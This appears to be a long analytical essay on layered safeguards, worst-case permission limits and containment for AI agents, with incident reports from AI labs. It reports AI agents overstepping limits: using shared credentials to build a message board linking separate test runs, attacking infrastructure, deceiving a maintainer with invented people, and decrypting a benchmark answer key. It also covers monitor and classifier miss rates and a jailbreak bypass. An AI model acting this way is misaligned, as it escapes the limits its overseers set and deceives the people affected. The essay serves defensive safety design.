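Shared credentials and services can link agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI gave many of its test runs the same credential for the package proxy, and agents used that credential to build their message board. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in July, but agents rebuilt the board without it because they still shared the proxy.

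Sharing information between agents can greatly increase the number that escape. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated from one another, the expected number of escapes is one. If they can all read one another's notes, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can use it.

One misconfiguration can also defeat two layers. In Anthropic's tests, the network block was supposed to keep agents off the internet, and the prompt told them they had no internet access. With the network open, that statement was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The second layer therefore probably made the first one's failure worse. Anthropic now asks its partners to write such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions, because an instruction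 still applies when the network is open.

Testers can also remove several layers with one decision. All three organisations had turned off the usual filters to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards in its released products would have blocked what happened in its tests. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. These layers might have helped a great deal, but they were missing from the tests where the network limits mattered most.

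### People who approve actions

Human approval seems a promising extra layer because a person doesn't share a model's weaknesses. As noted earlier, users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. That figure isn't a miss rate, because it covers all requests and not only those that should have been refused.

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that users approve, and s the share of harmless requests that they approve. Then

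0.93 = (1 − h)s + hm.

An overall approval rate of 93% doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. Users could reach 93% by refusing every harmful request and approving 93.9% of the harmless ones, or by approving every harmful request and 92.9% of the harmless ones.

To measure m, somebody would have to mix known harmful requests in with the real ones and count how many of the harmful ones are approved. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. Anthropic has published no such measurement for permission requests.

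It does report that approval fatigue, the fading attention described earlier, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. This may be a sensible shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic considers watching for trouble fallible too, because users have to notice that something has gone wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

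The AISI incident shows human review working under better conditions. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was examining one change proposed by a stranger, and doubting such proposals is part of a maintainer's job. A programmer who has just approved forty harmless commands is in a much worse position to notice a harmful one. AISI still found the result uncomfortably close, because in several cases it depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

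An operator who relies on approval should therefore ask for it rarely. The shop might require a manager's approval only for refunds above the agent's $50 limit, and show the manager the order and the customer's photograph on the same screen.

### A model that approves actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a model's decisions. Anthropic says it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what its user authorised. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, which may belong to somebody else.

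According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project usually go ahead without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fast first stage decides only whether to block the action. If it decides to block, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

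The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. An injected instruction on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. Anthropic left this material out partly to prevent the kind of shared failure that defeated its other monitor. A separate detector scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

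Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The 83% comes from 52 real overeager actions in its employees' sessions, each of which was either refused by an employee at the time or flagged afterwards. The other two sets were 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, used to count false alarms, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Measurement | First stage alone | Both stages |
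|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is also biased because it includes only actions that somebody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same things, the real miss rate is higher.

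The second stage more than doubled the number of misses. Multiplying miss rates works only when any layer can block an action on its own. In auto mode, both stages must agree to block an action, so the second stage can only release actions that the first would have stopped. It released about 11% of the overeager actions that reached it. But it also cut false alarms from 850 to about 40 in 10,000, and without that users might well have turned auto mode off.

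In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

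Anthropic also replayed three of its 2026 incidents through auto mode. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and 7% of the internal research model's. It may have missed most of the research model's actions because they looked like a normal hacking exercise, which it had instructions to allow. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents.

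A blocked agent can try something else, so auto mode also counts refusals. After three in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. If refusals came at random, an agent refused 66% of the time would reach three in a row after about seven actions on average. One refused 7% of the time would usually attempt more than 200 actions before reaching 20 refusals. The harm it could do before then depends on its permissions. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

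### Can another layer make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that extra safeguards can reduce safety. An added part makes the system more complicated and may itself cause an accident. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Managers may also take bigger risks because of the extra protection.

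The first danger, that a safeguard can itself cause a failure, is well known in engineering. In 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. OpenAI's proxy failed in a similar way. OpenAI had installed it partly so that agents wouldn't have to contact public package sites directly, and it became the agents' main route to the internet.

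A new layer can also block an old one. Corporate customers' security software monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack, but it couldn't monitor those inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. Anthropic offers logs instead, but acknowledges that they aren't the same as live monitoring. If live monitoring would stop a harmful agent within five minutes, and staff read the logs every eight hours, the agent could have up to 96 times as long to act.

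The evidence that having other safeguards made people less careful is more ambiguous. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. At OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Trust in the other safeguards may have influenced these decisions, but neither organisation says it did, and people also make such mistakes without other safeguards.

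The same layer can raise or lower the risk, depending on what its users would otherwise do. Anthropic warns that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully, but it is an improvement for someone who had switched off permission requests altogether.

Other researchers have found organisations where redundancy works well, and Sagan didn't claim that it never does. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and credited overlapping checks with much of the crews' safety record. But those crews practised constantly and saw small failures every day, so they had many chances to notice a check that had stopped working. An agent's operator may go months without any sign that a network block is missing.

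The beta-factor model gives a rough way to decide whether a layer is worth adding. In the earlier example, a fourth layer lowers the joint miss rate from 1.07% to 1.01%, which prevents about seven harmful actions per 10,000 attempts. If faults in the new layer let through more than seven additional harmful actions, it does net harm. The second layer prevents about 820 per 10,000, so it can have quite serious faults and still be worth adding.

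Slackened care is partly a testing problem. If engineers test only the whole system, one working layer can hide the failure of the others. They can instead switch off one layer at a time in a safe copy of the system and see what the rest still stop. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify network isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet connection, and confirm that the assigned task is solvable, since agents facing impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI recommends continuous testing because harmless-looking changes made weeks apart can together open a gap.

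Sagan's objection applies much less to removing a permission, because removal adds nothing that can break. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI blocked its research agents' access to the package proxy and then removed the proxy from that environment.

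## Is the worst case the right case to plan for?

Removing a permission also ends whatever useful work the agent did with it. If the work is valuable and the harm very unlikely, an operator who plans for the worst case may give up a lot of value for little added safety.

### Three rules for one agent

Suppose the online shop can give its agent full or limited access to the payment provider. With full access, the agent earns the shop $500 a day but has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of causing a $20 million loss. With limited access, it earns $250 a day and can't lose more than $5,000, the largest loss the shop has decided it can tolerate. The shop can also run no agent, which earns nothing and, for the moment, risks nothing.

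The expected value of full access, meaning its average result weighted by probability, is

$500 − $20,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $300 a day.

Limited access is worth about $250 on average, since an equally rare $5,000 loss would lower the average by only five cents. A shop that maximises expected value therefore chooses full access.

A shop that minimises its greatest possible loss will not use an agent. This holds even if an agent with limited access earned $4,000 a day, because the shop would still lose a net $1,000 on the worst day.

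A shop that sets a maximum tolerable loss first rules out every option that could lose more than that. Of the remaining options, limited access has the highest expected value, so the shop chooses it.

| Option | Expected value per day | Greatest loss | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $300 | $20 million | Highest expected value |
| Limited access | About $250 | $5,000 | Highest expected value under a cap |
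| No agent | $0 | $0 | Smallest greatest loss |

Planning for the worst permitted action amounts to following the rule that caps the greatest possible harm at H, from the earlier formula. The operator doesn't have to reduce that harm below H, and can weigh ordinary costs and benefits among the options that meet the cap. If the 1 in 100,000 estimate is right, following this rule costs the shop $50 a day, or $18,250 a year.

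If the true chance is 1 in 50,000, full access is worth only $100 a day, and a shop that maximises expected value would choose limited access too. The two options are about equal in value at 1 in 80,000. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the shop would have to run the agent for about 240,000 days, or 657 years, without a disaster. A thousand shops could gather the same evidence in eight months, but only if they all used the agent the same way and no attacker found a new method in the meantime.

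### Acting as if the worst were certain

The security writer Bruce Schneier made the best-known case against this kind of planning in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He describes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He objects that they consider only half of the cost-benefit calculation and expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that outcome impossible. He adds that the same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. If planes fly near volcanic ash, they may crash, but if they don't fly, organs may arrive too late for transplants. He also argues that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

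A cautious manager at the shop could block any agent by describing a chain of events that ends in ruin, because nobody could prove that it will never happen. Security departments sometimes turn down projects this way. Blocking the agent would lose the shop $250 a day, but no incident report would record that loss.

The complaint about costs and benefits applies to a shop that minimises its greatest loss. It applies much less to a shop that caps its loss, because that shop still compares earnings after ruling out the intolerable options. The complaint about proof is also weaker for agents than for Schneier's main example, terrorism, because the shop decides which requests its payment system accepts, while a government can't decide which attacks are possible. An engineer can show that the payment system rejects a $4,000 refund on a lamp. Schneier himself thinks that people who propose a change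 should have to justify it over the status quo, and at most companies that would apply to the people who propose using an agent.

His point about imagination still partly holds where harm passes through other people. The shop can read its code to see which messages the agent can send, but not how customers will respond to them. An apology for a cracked lamp could upset a customer who then causes a car crash. No sensible engineer would count this, but leaving it out means judging it too unlikely to matter. The principle therefore still requires some judgement about probability, though a much easier one than whether the odds of a disaster are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 80,000.

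### Doing nothing has a worst case too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes a related idea, the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. A nuclear power station might melt down, but a country that avoids nuclear power may burn coal instead, which brings risks to health and the climate. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and neglect others. For example, they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they often respond to how bad an outcome is without asking how likely it is.

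The shop's third option, using no agent, also carries risk, because employees would then pay the refunds and a fraudster can fool them. If employees could lose $6,000 in a day, even a shop that minimised its greatest possible loss would prefer the limited agent to none.

The difficulty is worse for an agent that prevents harm. Suppose a bank is considering an agent that freezes accounts when it detects theft. The worst use of this permission would be to freeze every customer's account on payday. But if the bank withholds the permission, thieves may empty accounts overnight. Both outcomes might exceed what the bank can tolerate, in which case a cap on worst-case harm would rule out both granting the permission and withholding it.

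Permissions are easier to divide than power stations, so the bank can often find an option in between. It could let the agent freeze up to 100 accounts for an hour each and wake someone to review them. If no such option exists, the principle doesn't determine what to do, and the bank has to compare the harms and their probabilities as well as it can.

Sunstein does not object to weaker forms of precaution, in which people spend reasonable sums on risks that are far from certain. Sachs (2011) defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that putting the burden of proof on firms makes it clear that they must research the risks of what they do. This argument applies well to agents, because the company that grants the permissions is usually best placed to find out what they allow.

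### Restrictions that only accumulate

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research raises a quieter objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He argues, much as Anderson does about tiger teams, that no observation can show a system to be secure, so no evidence can refute the claim that a protective measure is necessary. For example, Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice against such passwords, because somebody might guess it tomorrow.

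New attacks can therefore justify adding measures, but nothing can justify removing any. People also have no good way to rank the measures, and the list may become impossible to follow. For example, choosing a separate random password for each of 100 accounts, at the strength Herley considers, would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of π.

Herley also considers people who call a system insecure if a bad outcome can happen, whether or not it will, which is close to how an operator plans for the worst permitted action. If they defend a measure by saying that harm can happen without it, they are saying only that whatever the measure doesn't prevent remains possible. If an engineer at the shop wants to raise the $50 refund limit after a quiet year, a colleague can always reply that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

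The objection doesn't apply to claims that a measure is sufficient. If the shop claims that its payment system never releases more than $2,000 in any 24 hours, a larger total in any 24-hour period would refute the claim. A fixed loss limit H also gives the engineer a reason to remove restrictions. If the greatest possible loss stays within H without a restriction, the shop can drop that restriction unless it prevents enough ordinary losses to be worth keeping. This reply is weaker for an operator who also plans for limits failing, because somebody can always suppose that one more limit has failed. The operator needs to decide in advance how many simultaneous failures to plan for.

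Herley adds that unnecessary measures waste less if most of the work is done once, at the start. A refund ceiling takes a programmer perhaps a day to build. Requiring a manager to approve every refund takes up time every day, so the shop should demand better evidence that it is needed.

### When the odds are unknown

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to pay special attention to bad outcomes. One is that nobody can assign them precise probabilities. The other is that they may deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

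Sunstein (2024) takes up the first reason in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. The philosopher John Rawls thought that choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome made sense under uncertainty if the chooser also cared little about gains above what that option guaranteed, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Sunstein replies that people usually do care about what they give up. He would therefore ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much the chooser loses by avoiding the worse one.

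The shop can answer both questions without knowing the odds. The worst case is 4,000 times as bad with full access as with limited access, and avoiding it costs the shop $250 a day in earnings. If the shop could lose at most $6,000 with full access, giving up $250 a day to avoid that loss would be a poor bargain.

A $5,000 cap would still exclude that option, which is hard to defend unless $5,000 marks a real threshold, such as the size of the shop's cash reserve. But a shop that raised its cap whenever it saw a profitable option above it would soon have no cap. It is therefore safest to set H by what the operator can absorb, before anyone calculates what a higher figure would earn.

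Complete ignorance of the odds is rare, as Sunstein says, and people can often give a range. Suppose the shop's engineers put the daily chance of disaster between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20,000. The expected value of full access then ranges from a gain of $400 a day to a loss of $500. If full access beat limited access across the whole range, the shop could choose it on expected value without a better estimate. But here full access is better at the lowest odds of disaster and worse at the highest, so expected value can't settle the choice.

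Many people seem to find something like a cap natural. Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how to distribute goods in a society. Most wanted the highest average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. This is only indirect evidence, because participants were dividing goods between people rather than choosing among risks.

### Losses that end the business or fall on others

Irreversible losses also strengthen the case for a cap. An average is a good guide for someone who can last long enough for good and bad days to balance out. If the shop owns $2 million, a $20 million loss closes it, and it never gets the profitable days that would have followed. The chance of such a loss over ten years of full access is about 3.6%.

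Such a shop also can't pay the whole loss. It loses its own $2 million, and the other $18 million falls on customers, suppliers and anyone else it owes. The owner's private calculation is therefore

$500 − $2,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $480 a day,

although full access is worth only $300 when everyone's losses count. At a 1 in 50,000 chance, the owner still sees $460, while the true figure is $100 and limited access would be better overall. An owner who estimates the probability perfectly can therefore make the wrong choice for everyone else. The law could correct this by requiring insurance, but insurers would need an estimate of the same elusive probability.

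In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a further reason for caution on other people's behalf. She argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, and that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes should presume they give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. In one of her examples of a cautious attitude, the chooser squares the probability of the better outcome. For the shop's full access, 0.99999² is about 0.99998, which leaves a weight of 0.00002 on the disaster, twice its actual probability. The value of full access then drops to about $100 a day, well below that of limited access.

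However, this supports leaning towards caution, not setting a fixed cap. If full access earned $2,000 a day, it would be worth about $1,600 by the same calculation, and a cautious chooser would accept it. A shop with a $5,000 cap would still refuse. To defend this, the shop would have to argue that its estimate of the odds is too unreliable to use, or that it has no right to expose its customers to the loss, however much the access earned.

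### Official caution and the cost of waiting

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026 is stricter than a cap in some respects. The agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all.

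The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but the agencies don't say how to judge when that has happened. They write partly for operators of critical infrastructure, whose failures can harm many people outside the organisation, so their caution fits the argument about third parties.

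The agencies give no numerical threshold for "low-risk". They advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so an organisation could label a disastrous action low-risk because it seemed improbable. A cap on loss would exclude that action but allow sensitive work if the permissions kept the possible harm small enough. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

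Anthropic's economic case for going further is that the cost of not using agents grows as they become able to do work that once took a person or a team. It argues that the balance will eventually tip heavily towards adoption, provided that companies can make the products safe. Suppose a better model earns the shop $5,000 a day with full access and $2,500 with limited access, while the chance and size of the disaster stay the same. The cap now costs the shop $2,300 a day instead of $50. If the disaster also grows tenfold, the cap costs $500 a day. Anthropic says the possible damage is growing too, so $2,300 probably overstates the cost of the cap.

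Anthropic also argues that firm boundaries let people supervise agents less. It supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, and its sandbox has sharply cut permission prompts. Suppose the shop would pay someone $150 a day to watch an agent with full access, but could let a limited agent run alone. That person would have to prevent half of all disasters for full access to be worth as much as limited access.

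Limits can still make an agent less useful. The FIDES system, for instance, completed far fewer of the AgentDojo tasks than an unrestricted agent did. Anthropic sells agents, so it gains when customers decide that the benefits outweigh the risks. But it judged the blast radius of its own model Claude Mythos Preview too high to ship in April 2026, and said it expected to release models of similar ability more broadly as defenders strengthened critical systems.

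### What organisations do

Most evidence on practice comes from surveys, many funded by security vendors, which benefit when readers worry. The surveys are better evidence of which controls organisations choose than of how often agents cause harm.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any control. These answers may not conflict, because containment outside the model ranked near the top, and some respondents may have thought it covered the same thing. It isn't clear who paid for the survey.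 Zorz cites a vice-president at Illumio, which sells containment software, who explains the results by saying that companies plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found practices closer to the official advice. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and require human review for riskier ones. But when an agent goes beyond its defined scope, only 11% block the action automatically. Another 38% require human approval, and 24% require a log entry, though logging doesn't limit the loss.

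Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, commissioned a survey of 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. TechInformed reports that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access, with 29% reporting a measurable impact and 36% a near miss. In a larger study supported by Rubrik, another security company, 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent, according to the Australian news agency AAP. The figures differ partly because the surveys measured different things, and a "disruptive" incident need not be harmful. Neither figure includes the size of the losses, which an operator would need to calculate expected value.

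There is also some evidence that worry about agents holds back their use. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most security leaders in a December 2025 survey by Apono, which sells access controls, were slowing their agent projects because of the risks. The Cequence survey found that organisations had paused indefinitely or discontinued about 30% of their pilot projects. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about 15% of all pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Some of those projects may have deserved to stop, but others might have continued if managers had known the largest loss the agent could cause. Many of the stopped agents still had working credentials, so their owners still carried some of the risk without getting the benefits.

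## Does the principle hold for agents more capable than their designers?

Engineers estimate the largest harm an agent could do partly by thinking of things it might try. That works if they can think of everything the agent can. An agent more capable than the engineers may find a harmful use of its permissions that they missed.

### Same permissions, more ability

The set A contains every action sequence the system would carry out, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Write L for the sequences the engineers have listed, and F(c) for those that an agent of ability c can find and carry out. The engineers' estimate is the largest harm in L, but the most harm the agent can do is

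max { harm(a) : a ∈ F(c) }.

This maximum can rise as c grows, even if nobody changes a permission. The estimate is safe while F(c) lies inside L, but may be too low once the agent can find sequences outside L.

Suppose the shop's engineers have overlooked three ways to do serious harm. An agent with a 2% chance of finding each one has about a 6% chance of finding at least one. If the chance of finding each is 50%, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 88%.

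Anthropic has observed that better models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected paths, which fits this pattern. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to decrypt the answer key. Encryption had presumably been enough to stop models that couldn't recognise the test.

Ability matters even more when the barrier is software with undiscovered flaws. An agent that can find a flaw in the operating system running its sandbox may reach files its designers thought it couldn't. The first version of Claude Cowork had six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them worked from outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would have survived if the agent had taken full control inside it. An engineer planning for a very capable agent should rely on those two and treat the other four as extra protection.

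Some limits depend much less on the agent's ability. A more capable agent still can't pay out more than the $5,000 in the shop's separate refund account, unless it can influence a person or process that adds money to the account. Designers who assume that an agent will do anything its sandbox allows also account for sequences of actions that nobody has listed, as long as the agent can't escape the sandbox.

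A company should therefore redo its worst-case calculation when it changes the model, even if it changes nothing else. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in. Anthropic notes that a single new generation of model can significantly change what agents can do. Switching models may take only one line in a settings file, which makes the recalculation easy to skip.

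### The Mythos Preview decision

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do. According to its system card, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners for defensive work, although its policy on catastrophic risks didn't require the restriction.

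Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, meaning it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because misaligned actions were rare but could be very concerning in such a capable model. Before staff began using an early version widely, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems.

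The model's ability was also hard to measure. It scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. Designers may therefore be least sure what an agent can do when its abilities matter most.

Anthropic could decide only who got the model and which requests the model would help with. It couldn't set the permissions on an attacker's computer the way a shop can restrict its own refund agent, so narrower permissions at each customer would not have solved Anthropic's problem.

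On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it said it had made safe for general use. Its main justification was new classifiers, which send requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards only to vetted partners, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

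Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The classifiers made harmful help less likely, and handing a request to an older model limits the capability available to answer it. But the handoff happens only when a classifier recognises the request, so the release didn't set a firm limit on the harm.

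Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

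When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

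The company has kept the same division since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar hand-off to less capable models and says that legitimate security and biology teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

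### An agent that only gives advice

Suppose the shop also has an adviser, an agent whose only permission is to write text to one engineer. Its authority is wider and includes whatever the engineer does because of its advice.

For example, the adviser might recommend lifting the $2,000 daily refund ceiling for an hour while the shop moves its payment system to a new server. If the engineer agrees, the shop loses that protection even though the adviser cannot change the ceiling itself. The adviser might also write a 300-line script that the engineer runs without understanding every line.

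Early work on AI containment considered this arrangement as a way to use a machine more intelligent than people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses "oracle" to mean a confined system that only answers questions. It argues that oracles are strictly safer than AIs that can act more generally, but still not particularly safe, because people can fall for traps and manipulation or become dependent on the answers.

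The first half of that argument follows from the sets of permitted actions. An agent with more tools can usually write advice too, so it can do everything the adviser can, and the adviser's worst case can't be worse than that agent's. But the adviser's worst case may be nearly as bad if the engineer does whatever the adviser recommends.

It is uncertain how easily a very capable agent could talk someone into a harmful act. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, one ordinary email got an employee to run a malicious prompt, though a person wrote that email. In the AI Security Institute's incident, a software maintainer refused malicious code despite pressure from people the agent had invented. Both cases provide little evidence about an agent that has earned an engineer's trust through months of good advice. Some users also need no persuading because they already intend harm, and Anthropic warned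 at Fable 5's launch that information or advice alone could help a malicious user cause serious harm.

Limits can still bound the adviser's effects, because it can cause no more than its reader can, counting the people and programs the reader can influence. The shop can therefore choose a reader with few permissions, or require a second employee who hasn't seen the advice to approve any change to the ceiling.

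Designers can also prevent anyone on duty from lifting the limit on an agent's permissions, so the agent gains nothing by persuading them. The first version of Cowork worked this way. Unlike Claude Code, it had no component that could grant the agent an exception to its isolation.

The form of the advice matters too. If the adviser must pick one of eight prewritten recommendations, each choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the engineer can study all eight beforehand. If it may write 200 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ possible messages. Most are nonsense, but nobody can review the rest in advance.

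A reader can sometimes check an answer without trusting its source. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days and the company published that September. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of what the agents intended, so people mainly have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. The shop has no such checker for advice about moving a payment system. It can test the change on a copy first, but a harmful effect may appear only later or under conditions the test didn't include.

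### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more demanding standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be a catastrophe, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power. An AI could pass by failing safely, for instance by noticing that something strange had happened and suspending itself.

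If the refund agent is told to reduce the number of open complaints, it might pay customers to stop writing under its present permissions, or make it impossible for anyone to complain if it had unlimited power. The refund ceiling limits how much it can pay, but the goal is still faulty, as the omnipotence test shows.

The test applies the broader non-adversarial principle, which says that an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with the people running it. If an AI has an off switch, designers should first ask how to build an AI that wants the switch to work, and only then how to guard the switch. They should not build a system that looks for ways to harm them and then rely on restraining it.

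Yudkowsky agrees with worst-case designers that safety shouldn't rest on a guess about what the agent won't do. He offers an analogy in which engineers discover that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. They would fix the bug even if the next such alignment were a century away. He also wants an AI to take only the kinds of action that people have already approved. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applies the same rule to access.

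Worst-case design assumes the agent will make the worst choice available, so it relies on the limits of A for safety. The omnipotence test instead removes those limits and relies on the agent's choices, so an agent that is safe only because of its sandbox fails the test.

Yudkowsky counts it as a design failure if an AI searches for a way around a security measure, even if it doesn't find one. Once it is searching, the designers depend on having thought of every route, and they can't be confident they have if the AI is more capable than they are. He would still build barriers, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) around a computer whose AI is designed not to want unapproved contact with the outside world. But he treats the cage as a second line of defence, much like the containment building at a nuclear power station, which is there even though the operators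 don't intend the core to melt.

### Limits without a solution to alignment

The strongest practical reply is that designers can build limits now, but nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI that would reliably pass the omnipotence test. A capable enough system that searches broadly for ways to fetch coffee will also find that it can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off. Its designers then have to keep it from resisting the switch without stopping the useful search, and other safety measures raise similar problems.

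Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that wants to hurt them when they could write different code. Developers of a trained language model have to adjust the training and then test the resulting behaviour, because there is no line of code to replace. Anthropic reported good alignment results for Mythos Preview, but warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. An operator who waited for a better method would have no protection in the meantime.

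Passing the test wouldn't remove the need for limits either. The test is based on a hypothetical AI that knows everything, but many real failures happen because an agent lacks information. A real assistant with equally good intentions can still email the wrong Mike or fail to recognise a forged invoice, and a limit contains the damage.

Restrictions can also give people time, but this helps only if they use it. Anthropic spent part of the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 strengthening its classifiers, while its partners used the restricted model to repair important software. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks developers can build AI safely, but only if they move slowly enough.

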